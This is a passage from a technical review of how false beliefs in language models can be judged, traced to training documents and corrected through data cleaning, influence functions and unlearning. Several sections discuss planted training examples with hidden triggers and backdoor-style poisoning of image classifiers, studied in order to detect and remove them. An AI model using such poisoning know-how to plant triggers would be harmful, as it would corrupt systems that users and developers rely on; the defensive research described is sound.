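| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct one first | Both, incorrect one first |
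|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored almost as well as these models did without documents. Accuracy fell when the models were given only an incorrect document, but this was partly because the prompt told them to answer from the document. The clearest result is that GPT-4o lost 13 points when the incorrect document came first, although the evidence was the same. These models are now old, but Khatri and colleagues also found that shuffling the search results changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice of class for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they reran the test without shuffling. A checker should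 therefore present the evidence in more than one order and treat a verdict that changes as unsettled.

Meditron3 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training. The two scored nearly the same on ordinary medical exams, but Meditron3 was much better at using correct documents and resisting incorrect ones. A good exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge conflicting sources.

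### Majority opinion and false balance

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most of them, and they won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. A model that removed every medical claim most doctors rejected at the time would have removed this correct claim. A model that treats majority opinion as truth could therefore make a mistaken consensus harder to overturn.

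Agreement among specialists is still evidence, especially if they reached the same conclusion by different methods. Most claims that nearly all specialists reject are wrong. The ulcer case justifies keeping a minority view along with the evidence for it, but not giving that view the same probability as the established one. Doctors changed their minds because of experiments and trials, and a model can take such evidence into account only if nobody has removed it.

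Agreement among specialists is a much better guide than the number of documents that support a claim. Liu and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. After their program flagged the conflict in its sources, the model switched to the wrong answer, that chewing gum is itself illegal, because several authoritative-looking pages contained that claim. Their method gives every document equal weight. Having one model first rate how trustworthy the documents were raised its accuracy on the whole test only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

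The opposite danger is false balance, which means presenting a weak view as the equal of a strong one. Any rule that tells a model to report both sides carries this risk. For example, HealthContradict has web pages on both sides of whether mobile phones can cause cancer, and its experts' answer is no. A model that gave the two sides equal space would leave readers less well informed than one that answered no. A model can also improve its ConflictScore, where lower is better, by hedging a well-established claim because one poor document contradicts it.

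Part of the remedy is to treat a claim as disputed only when competent people still disagree after seeing the evidence. One opposing document is not enough. Cattan and colleagues want a model to answer directly when the sources agree and to disregard a source that is wrong. They found that even their best model often hedged unnecessarily on questions with one right answer. When a dispute is real, a model can give a balanced answer without presenting the views as equal by stating how many specialists hold each view and how strong their evidence is, as in "Most specialists think X, and a minority disagree because of Y."

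### Whether a neutral judge exists

These remedies depend on someone deciding who is competent and which evidence counts, and one objection is that nobody can do this neutrally. Models are not neutral by default. Schuster and colleagues found that they prefer certain kinds of source, and *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they respond strongly to how a question is framed. The 2026 paper also notes that a single rating for each source is too crude, because a source may be reliable on one subject but not another.

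Human judgements can also be wrong or debatable. When Usmanova and colleagues had two people review a sample of apparent errors by fact-checking systems, both judged 38% to be mistakes in the official labels or debatable cases. Liu and colleagues reviewed 50 apparent errors on ConflictBench and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels. The fact-checking systems also chose "refuted" too often on real-world claims, where "conflicting evidence" was a permitted verdict. A developer who removed every claim the systems marked "refuted" would therefore remove some disputed claims too.

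The objection is most serious when one organisation decides for everyone which claims are false, as in Elon Musk's plan to have the model Grok rewrite its own training data. But leaving the corpus alone is not neutral either, because a model then favours the claims its documents repeat most consistently. A developer can make the judgement less arbitrary by publishing the tests, recording the evidence for each verdict, using judges with different views and allowing people to appeal. These steps do not guarantee a neutral result, but they let outsiders find biased decisions and have them reversed.

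### Attribution

Attributing claims to their sources avoids many of these decisions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most training text into records of who claimed what. The sentence "X" becomes "source S asserted X", with the date. The record can be true even if X is false. Attribution also works for sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", and for preferences, such as "Red is the best color". People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that a particular person wrote "torture is wrong".

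Attributing a claim to the people who hold it preserves information that removal would destroy, including the history of mistaken ideas. But it can also leave falsehoods uncorrected. "Some people hold that vaccines cause autism" is true, and a model could repeat it without mentioning that large studies have found no link. If a developer attributed every claim, the model would never have to state whether any of them was true.

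In Bengio and colleagues' design, whenever the training data records that someone asserted X, the model must also consider the separate statement "X is true" as a possible explanation and estimate its probability. The model favours theories that fit direct observations and does not have to accept the current scientific consensus. The paper does not include a working program for converting the text. The design also assumes that facts usually explain what people write better than other causes do, which the researchers say developers would have to test.

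More immediately, a model may learn the claim and ignore the label. Slocum and colleagues found that adding disclaimers to documents that asserted false facts weakened the resulting beliefs only when the facts were egregiously false. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents with strongly worded warnings, before and after the text, that the content was fictional. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. When Penman asked about the documents' contents, the model identified them as fictional only about 9% of the time.

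Penman then tried changing the training process instead of the documents.

1. A copy of the model reads a document together with a statement that it is fictional, and answers questions accordingly.
2. A small additional network learns to adjust the weight changes that come from ordinary fine-tuning, so that a model trained without the statement gives similar answers.
3. The additional network stays fixed while the model trains on new documents, and the developer removes it afterwards.

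With this method, the model identified the content as fictional in 76 to 94% of answers, depending on the material. Another version taught the model to attribute the content to a safety evaluation by Redwood Research, a research organisation, and the model did so in 90 to 99% of cases. A model can therefore learn where a claim came from, even if ordinary fine-tuning on labelled text does not teach it to. The method needs a new network for each model and each kind of label, which takes about 190 hours of GPU time, and Penman tested it on only one fairly small model.

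Labels have worked much better in prompts than in training data. The larger models in Gracia's study of corrected EU texts nearly always chose the right passage when the prompt identified the correction. A developer who adds dates, definitions or attributions to a corpus has to test whether the trained model uses them.

### When to remove a claim

For a claim that has got through the four tests, the decision depends on how likely it is to be false and how harmful each mistake would be. Let $q$ be the probability that it is false, $C_{\text{remove}}$ the cost of removing a true claim, and $C_{\text{keep}}$ the cost of keeping a false one. Removing the claim has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{remove}}$, and keeping it has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{keep}}$. Removal is cheaper only if

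$$q > \frac{C_{\text{remove}}}{C_{\text{remove}} + C_{\text{keep}}}.$$

If removing a true claim is four times as harmful as keeping a false one, the threshold is 80%. In the earlier example of a million claims, flags from a single check are right only 27% of the time, far below the threshold. Flags that an independent second check confirms are right 87% of the time, which is above it. When flags fall below the threshold, the developer should keep the claims and look for better evidence.

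The harm from a wrong decision varies from claim to claim. A false belief about the maximum dose of a drug could kill someone. If keeping it is nine times as harmful as removing a true one, the threshold for removing it falls to 0.1. It would then be better for the model to send people to an official source until someone has checked the dose than to wait until the error is nearly certain.

The rule compares only two options, and attribution or suspending judgement may be better than both. Suppose that removing a true claim does 4 units of harm, keeping a false one does 1, and attributing the claim does 0.3 whether it is true or false, because the model's answers become longer and less direct. Attribution then does the least expected harm for any $q$ between 0.3 and 0.925. But if the model still asserts the claim despite the attribution, as in Penman's experiment with warnings, attribution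 will be no better than keeping the claim unchanged.

The rule also requires probabilities that match how often claims are false. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, the average gap between the decision models' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points, and seven of the 11 models were overconfident. Those figures are for classifying conflicts, but a similar error in estimating whether a claim is false could lead a developer to remove a claim that should be kept. If a checker gives a claim an 85% probability of being false and is overconfident by 19 points, the real probability is 66%, so a developer with an 80% threshold should keep the claim.

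A checker's probabilities can still be more useful than its final verdicts. When Khatri and colleagues planted a false page, the decision models rarely rated "misinformation" as the most likely class, but they usually gave it a higher probability than they did for unaltered pages. For ten of the 11 models, this probability separated planted pages from unaltered ones with an AUROC of at least 0.75. A developer could use a low threshold to select claims for further checks and a high one to decide which to remove.

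### Why one probability cannot represent a dispute

Suppose that ten experts each put the probability that a claim is false at 50%. They agree that they do not know, so a model should say that the evidence is inconclusive. Now suppose that five of them say 10% and the other five say 90%. The average is still 50%, but no expert holds that view, so the model should describe the two positions and the reasons for them.

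Averaging can also lead to a bad decision about removal. If eight experts put the probability that a claim is false at 98% and two put it at 10%, the average is 80.4%, just over the 80% threshold. The developer would then remove a claim that a fifth of the experts consider probably true. A majority vote would hide the disagreement completely.

Hase and colleagues raise this problem for the labels that researchers use to train and test models. As an example, they ask how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Most people do not know enough to answer, experts can reasonably disagree because the evidence is incomplete, and people are poor at expressing such uncertainty in numbers. When answers form two groups, neither the average nor the majority vote represents them well, and models trained on majority labels do not learn how much people disagree.

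A developer should therefore keep each expert's estimate, along with who made it and on what evidence. If the estimates form distinct groups, the claim should be classed as disputed, whatever their average. A single probability is a reasonable summary only when the estimates are close together.

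## Tracing a false belief to documents and correcting them

A developer who has established that a model's belief is false can look for the training documents that caused it. A program can search the corpus for text that matches the model's answer, or use the model's weights to estimate which documents made that answer more likely. Correcting these documents can keep the next model from learning the same error, and they may contain other errors worth checking.

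### Searching for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches this data while a user waits. For the largest model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. The program finds every stretch of the model's answer that appears word for word in the corpus and is not part of a longer match.
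2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks the lowest products, which belong to long stretches with rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by the words they share with the user's question and the model's answer.

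The search is fast because the developers build a sorted index of the corpus in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. A search took 4.46 seconds on average, for answers averaging 458 tokens.

If a model answered a question about the working-time directive by repeating the misprinted French sentence, this search would find the uncorrected page at once. It would not help if the model answered "one year" in English, because the French page shares no words with that answer and "one year" appears in many unrelated documents.

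A match also does not show that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same sentence from another copy or put it together itself. Liu and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion or treating a match as evidence that the answer is true. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can use this method only on models with public training data, such as OLMo.

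### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to find out what a document contributed is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for every document, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write it as

$$\tau(d, q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(d).$$

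- $d$ is a training document, and $q$ is a question together with the answer under investigation.
- $L(q)$ is the model's loss on that answer, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. $L(d)$ is the average loss over the document's tokens.
- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number shows how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
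- $H$ is the Hessian, a table that shows how each number in the gradient of the training loss changes as each weight changes. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, turns the document's gradient into an estimate of how far the document moves each weight.
- The symbol $\top$ marks a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with $\nabla_\theta L(q) = (0.4, -0.1)$ and $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(d) = (0.1, 0.3)$. The first parameter contributes 0.04 and the second −0.03, so the score is 0.01, and giving the document more weight would make the answer slightly more likely.

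The formula is hard to use at scale. A model with 1 billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers approximate it, often by treating each layer separately. The gradients are also large. At two bytes per number, one document's gradient takes up 2 gigabytes, and the gradients of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would total more than 6 million terabytes. Recomputing them for each batch of questions avoids storing them, but takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens.

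Another difficulty is that training spreads the effect of one document thinly over billions of weights, which makes the signal noisy. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model's activations rather than its weights. It compares the activations for two texts, and how those activations would have to change to make each text's answer more likely. This takes thousands of numbers per document instead of billions.

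They tested the method on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on data that included planted examples, which were either harmful or contained a hidden trigger. At least 98% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were planted. With the best of six other methods, the share was 43 to 56% for harmful examples and under 10% for those with a trigger. The planted examples in each test all shared either harmful content or the trigger, which probably makes them easier to find than the few documents that state a particular fact.

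### How well tracing finds the source of a fact

If a question and its source share a rare name, a simple word search will find the source, so a test that allows this is a poor measure of influence. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut by changing names in the supporting documents to related but wrong ones, such as replacing Microsoft with Google. The altered documents contained coherent but false claims, so the test resembles tracing a false belief. The table gives each method's recall, the share of the supporting documents it ranked in its top 50.

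| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| EK-FAC, an approximate influence function | 0.465 | 0.485 | not scalable |

Gradients clearly outperformed word search when the researchers compared only the gradients' directions, which is what "similarity" means here. But for the largest model, they were no better than activations, which take less computation. With either method, the top-ranked document for that model was nearly always a supporting one. A developer could therefore use these methods to find one example of the error, but would miss more than a third of the copies when trying to find them all.

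Another test in the same benchmark was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of similar requests to the harmless examples, the score of LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.627 to 0.372 (1 is perfect) on the largest model. LESS ranked texts highly for sharing the unsafe examples' style, even when they didn't have the same effect. A corrigendum often quotes the wording it corrects, so it could rank high for the same reason. A developer who deleted the top-ranked documents without reading them might delete the correction along with the error.

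In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) included such look-alikes in their test. They used language models to write 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that do not exist, and continued the pretraining of nine models on them. The training text also included paraphrases of each article and look-alikes that kept its topic and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed to answer questions about it. They then questioned the models and tried to find the source of each answer, comparing 11 text-search methods with a ranking program they had trained on answers with known sources. The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct document ranked in the top ten.

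| How the researchers asked the question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Within a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| With many words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |

False beliefs often appear indirectly, such as when a model advises a haulier to shred its timesheets after 18 months. For answers to indirect questions, even the trained ranker failed to find the source more than 80% of the time. Restating the belief as a direct question ("How long must the haulier keep its timesheets?") and tracing that answer would probably help. The ranker may also do worse on real documents, since it was trained on articles from the same invented collection it was tested on.

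### Why repeated errors are hard to trace

Errors that many documents repeat are the most likely to survive training, and repetition also makes them harder to trace. Yu and colleagues showed this with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned the answers only from the fine-tuning documents. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured how many of those documents a tracing method ranked in its top $N$.

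As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the recall of TRAK, a gradient method, fell from about 0.9 to less than 0.1, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero and also worsened EK-FAC's results. Word search worked well throughout because each function had a unique name, which the retention period for timesheets does not have.

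Part of the cause is that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, while the usual score averages over all of them. The loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor $1-p$ is 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the score. The expression on the right omits this factor. It is the gradient of the negative log-odds, which does not shrink in this way.

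Yu and colleagues changed the loss to the negative log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents mixed in, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

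The researchers also checked whether the documents they found had mattered. On FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark, they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Its factual accuracy fell by up to 30% with EK-FAC's original scores and by up to 46% with both changes. A larger fall means the method found more of the documents the model had relied on.

Removing documents works less well when the cause is spread across much of the corpus. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Penalising small clusters of tokens during pretraining, about 2% of the total, cut toxicity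 by a factor of 4 to 10. Although toxicity is not a factual belief, a misconception that appears in passing on thousands of otherwise sound pages could be similarly hard to remove by dropping documents.

### Beliefs with no source document

An implicit belief may not be stated in any training document. If a model believes that swallows have gills, an influence function may point only to an accurate sentence about fish and a harmless simile.

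Text that is only loosely related to an answer can also influence it. Matlin and colleagues cite a study in which influential documents supported an answer without stating the fact, by strengthening the model's general expectations about the subject or the type of relation. For the belief that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, such documents might include news reports about his career there. The benchmarks provide little evidence about these cases because each of their facts has documents that state it. Yu and colleagues leave to future work the facts whose support is scattered over several documents.

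A developer can instead ask the model for its reasons and trace each one separately. If the model gives a one-year retention period as its reason for concluding that the haulier may shred the timesheets, the developer can search for the source of that period and may find the uncorrected directive. Correcting the directive could remove the basis for the conclusion. If every reason is true, as with the fish and the simile, it is better to add a document stating the missing fact that swallows breathe with lungs. The model's explanation may not match how it formed the belief, so the developer should treat it as a lead to check.

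A model cannot trace a false belief to its source documents from memory alone, because ordinary pretraining does not teach it which document each fact came from. Khalifa and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, trained models to cite documents from their pretraining data. A developer has to build this method into the training, so it does not help with a model that already exists.

### Having a model mark errors in the corpus

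Tracing starts from a belief that someone already suspects is false, but a developer can also look for errors in the documents before a model trains on them. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash annotate about 4.5 million of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, an English pretraining corpus.

The researchers prompted the model to list factual claims that were clearly wrong, such as incorrect dates, numbers, names and attributions. It had to quote each claim exactly and explain in one sentence why the claim was wrong. It had to leave out opinions, vague generalisations, and statements that were once true unless they were clearly wrong today. If it was uncertain, it had to list nothing, because the researchers considered a false alarm worse than a missed error.

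Gemini found an average of 0.35 errors per document and none in 72% of documents. That makes about 1.6 million errors in the sample. If the rest of the corpus is similar, it contains nearly 200 million errors in total.

These counts are rough because Gemini was prompted to judge from general knowledge. GPT-5.4, also judging from general knowledge, missed most of the wrong words in Japanese newspaper articles. An annotator that had learned the one-year retention period would accept the misprint and might mark the correct text as wrong. But the annotations include quotations, so a second program could check each quoted claim against outside evidence and correct only those words if the claim is wrong.

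Meng and colleagues used the annotations to choose documents, not to correct errors. An AI agent wrote programs to select training text, trained a small model on each selection and kept the programs that gave the best results. The agent could use the number of factual errors in a document and features such as its length, the variety of its wording and how easily another model could predict its text.

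In one comparison, the agent could use only Gemini's counts of factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps. Loss on unseen text was 0.95021 bits per byte, compared with 0.95037 when the agent could use only predictability and 0.95181 for a random selection. The annotations therefore helped only slightly more than predictability, which takes much less compute to measure, and the two selection programs that the paper presents as its main result do not use them.

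The score was also a poor test of whether cleaning the corpus makes a model more accurate. The unseen text also came from ClimbMix and presumably contained errors at a similar rate, so a model that had learned common errors would predict it better. To find out whether removing the marked errors reduces false beliefs, someone would have to ask the trained models about those facts.

### What to do with a document that contains an error

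A developer who finds a document with an error has four main options: delete it, rewrite the wrong passage, leave it and add correct documents, or label it. We can compare the first three with a simple count. Suppose 100 documents state the retention period, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, and the model copies these frequencies, as it would without other information. It then gives the right answer a probability of 40%.

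| Action | Probability of the right answer after 30 documents | Documents needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Delete wrong documents | 57% | 56 |
| Rewrite wrong documents with the right answer | 70% | 50 |
| Add correct documents | 54% | 500 |

Rewriting has the largest effect per document because it replaces a wrong statement with a right one. It also keeps the rest of the text, which matters for a directive with one misprint among many correct provisions. But rewriting can introduce new errors, and it falsifies the historical record unless the new text mentions the change. For the directive, the developer could write "deux ans" and note that the version of 23 March 2002 had "un an". Using a model to rewrite a whole corpus increases both the benefit and the risk.

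Deleting a document is simpler than correcting it and cannot add an error. Deletion suits documents that are mostly wrong, such as a paper retracted because its data were invented. But deleting a document with one wrong figure throws away a lot of accurate text. Deletion also doesn't supply the right answer, so the model may guess if no other document in the corpus contains it.

Adding correct documents takes the most text, but the developer does not have to find the wrong ones. If the developer has found only 30 of the 60 wrong documents, deleting those 30 cannot raise the probability above 57%, and rewriting them cannot raise it above 70%. Adding documents has no such limit. The new documents should vary in wording and language, since a correction in English may not carry over to French.

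The count is only a guide to how much the corrections will change the model's belief. A few corrections could have a larger effect than you would expect from the table if their style is one the model has learned to associate with accurate text, and many copies of one sentence could have a smaller one.

### Labels in training documents

Labelling preserves the whole text and takes little work, but the evidence that it works is mixed. The reliability tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues and the location labels used by Mukherjee and colleagues had small effects, and Penman's warnings that documents were fictional mostly failed.

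This may be because the model can still lower its loss by making "un an" more probable, even after a notice that the next sentence contains an error. The easiest change may be one that makes it more probable with or without the notice. For the label to protect the model, training has to include examples where distinguishing the two cases lowers the loss. Krasheninnikov's tags worked this way because the model was also trained on questions whose answers agreed with one tag's definitions and contradicted the other's.

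If this explanation is right, labeling a single document will do little. Labeling should work better if the developer puts the same label on thousands of documents and also includes text with the right answers, so that the label helps the model predict which answer comes next. The evidence for this comes from small models and mostly artificial data.

A developer can also keep the wrong words in the document but leave them out of the loss. The model then reads "un an" as context for what follows, such as an explanation of the misprint, but training does not reward it for producing those words. The developer must know exactly where the error is, which annotations like those in *AutoData* show. The closest evidence for this method is the experiment on toxicity, where acting on a small share of the tokens worked much better than deleting whole documents.

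### When the developer finds only some of the errors

A developer will rarely find every document that contains an error. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, were the first to define this as a problem of its own. They call the corrupted part of the training data $S_m$ and the part that the developer has identified $S_f$. The fraction identified is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

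A good correction restores the right answers on the inputs that the corrupted data affected and leaves accuracy on other inputs unchanged, even when $\alpha$ is small.

Earlier research on unlearning was mostly about privacy. When someone asks a company to remove their records from a model, the company knows which records to remove, and the ideal result is a model retrained without them. This standard fails for errors in the training data, because the retrained model learns again from every error the developer missed.

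Goel and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They added a small white pattern to the corner of 1% of the images and gave all of these the same label, so that the trained model would assign that label to any image with the pattern.

- 1% of 50,000 is 500 manipulated images.
- A developer who identifies 80% of them removes 400.
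- The remaining 49,600 images include 100 manipulated ones, or about 0.2%.

Training a new model from scratch on the remaining images still failed to remove the effect of the pattern. This fits the researchers' finding that the methods behaved in much the same way when they manipulated only 0.2% of the images (also 100 images) to begin with.

The second manipulation swapped labels between two similar classes, cats and dogs. It needed 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images, to have a clear effect on CIFAR-10. With this manipulation, retraining improved the model steadily as the developer identified more of the wrong labels.

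The difference probably depends on whether the training data includes correct examples that contradict the error. Half of the 5,000 cat images were labeled "dog". Removing 80% of those mislabeled images leaves 500, alongside 2,500 correctly labeled ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 50% to 17%. But every image with the white pattern had the wrong label, so after the developer removes 400 of them, the training data still has no correctly labeled images with the pattern to contradict the remaining 100.

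Each deletion of the French misprint helps if the French part of the corpus contains many copies with the right period. If it contains none, deleting 80% of the wrong copies may achieve little, and it would be better to add correct ones.

### Correcting more than the developer has found

One existing method, Foster and colleagues' Selective Synaptic Dampening, did work with few identified images. It changes the trained model instead of retraining it.

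1. For each weight, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that weight, once on the identified images and once on the rest.
2. It divides the first figure by the second.
3. If the result is above a threshold, it shrinks the weight, and the higher the result, the more it shrinks it.

The method removed the effect of the white pattern even when the developer had identified only 10% of the manipulated images (50 out of 500). However, accuracy on other images fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The method failed completely on the swapped labels. None of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested worked well on both manipulations when the developer had identified 80% or less of the bad data.

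Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to where the model stores each error. For the white pattern, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important for the manipulated images as for the rest. For the swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, so there was no small group of weights to shrink. A false belief about a single fact may depend on a few weights, but a misconception tied to many other beliefs, like the confusion between cats and dogs, may have no such group.

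Scrub, a method that pushes a model away from wrong labels, worked on medical images even when the developer had identified few of the errors. The images had only two possible labels, so rejecting the wrong one left only the right one. A model that stops believing in a one-year retention period has many other periods to choose from, so removing the error may not be enough to make it give the correct period.

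The known errors in a real corpus may also be less typical of the unknown ones than they were in the experiments, where Goel and colleagues drew them at random. A developer who searches for the wording of the French directive will find verbatim copies but miss summaries, translations and advice that relies on the wrong period, so the remaining errors will differ from those found. The experiments also did not include sound data wrongly identified as corrupt, though fact-checking programs produce many such false positives.

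Later work has improved on these results, still mainly with images. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) classifies the problem by how much of the corrupted data the developer has found and how regular the corruption is. Earlier methods worked only for some combinations of the two and failed mainly when the regularity changed. The paper's method is the first to do well across all of them. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) covers the case where someone has a sample of the corrupted data but no access to the training set, as when a company releases a model without its corpus.

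In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Reload on the same kinds of manipulation. Reload takes one step of gradient ascent (moving the weights to raise the loss on the bad data), resets the weights most tied to that data, and trains the model again on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, it restored high accuracy even when the developer had identified only ten of them. An older method did better on poisoned CIFAR-100 images but needed much more computation. Newatia and colleagues also used Reload to make language models forget invented authors, but that task differs from correcting an error when only some of its sources are known.

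One advantage of text over images is that many errors are exact copies. After finding one misprint, a developer can search for the sentence and find every verbatim copy, even in trillions of tokens. The developer could then use methods based on activations or gradients to look for paraphrases. Goel and colleagues suggest using identified examples to detect others, but note that this may be impossible when there are few examples and the corruption is hard to recognise.

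### Retraining on the corrected corpus

Training a new model on the corrected corpus is the most thorough way to apply corrections, because the new model is never trained on the removed text, but it is also the most expensive. A developer would not repeat a training run on trillions of tokens to fix one misprint, but can save up corrections and apply them all when training the next model.

It makes sense to test the corrections on a smaller scale first. Matlin and colleagues recommend trying an uncertain change in a limited experiment, for example near the end of a training run, and measuring its effect on other abilities as well as on the target. They also warn that an influence score measures what a document contributed to an existing model. It does not predict what changing the document will do in another run, because the value of a text depends on what the model has already learned. A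 correction that works in a small model could therefore have less effect in a larger one that learned the error from documents the developer did not find.

Continuing to train the existing model on the corrected documents takes less compute than retraining from scratch. But the existing model already has the false belief and may keep it. Similarly, the models that Churina and colleagues trained on an even mixture of true and false statements mostly kept their true beliefs. The developer may therefore need many more documents with the right answer than with the wrong one.

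## Changing the trained model directly

A developer who cannot wait for the next training run can change the weights of the existing model. The three main methods are training the model away from the wrong answer (unlearning), altering the weights that appear to store the fact (model editing), and fine-tuning the model on documents that state the correct claim. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that editing has a set target, whereas unlearning may remove a claim without replacing it.

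### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Pretraining moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent goes the other way.

1. The developer collects questions $x$ together with the wrong answers $y$ that the model gives, such as "one year".
2. The training program works out how each weight affects the probability of the wrong answer.
3. It moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the answer less likely, and repeats.

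The program is minimising the average of

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which has no lowest value, since the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The steps don't get smaller either. The gradient's factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, shrinks as a model learns an answer and grows as it forgets one, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving.

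In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model forget a set of invented authors. When they asked it about the professions of one author's parents, it repeated the word "always" over and over. The usual automatic scores were all zero, which counts as perfect forgetting.

One common safeguard is to add a set of questions $x_k$ whose answers $y_k$ the model should keep. The program then minimises

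$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_k \mid x_k),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts. Another, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows down as it succeeds. If $r$ is the wrong answer's current probability divided by its original one, NPO in effect multiplies each gradient ascent step by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the probability has dropped to a tenth of its initial value.

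### The squeezing effect

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so whatever "one year" loses, other answers gain. Suppose that each answer has its own score $z_i$ and a probability proportional to $e^{z_i}$. A gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ against "one year" then raises the score of every other answer by $\eta p_i$, so the answer that is already most likely gains the most. With a step size of 1, the probabilities develop like this:

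| Answer | Before | After three steps | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| Twelve months | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| Two years | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Six months | 10% | 16% | 10% |

The model has stopped saying "one year", but it believes exactly what it believed before, and the right answer is no more likely than at the start. A real network doesn't behave this exactly, because its answers share weights, and making one less likely can also make similar ones less likely. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 work on how single training steps change a model's predictions, describes the same pattern, which it calls the squeezing effect, and reports that the effect gets stronger as the suppressed answer becomes less likely. Continuing to push the answer down therefore makes the problem worse.

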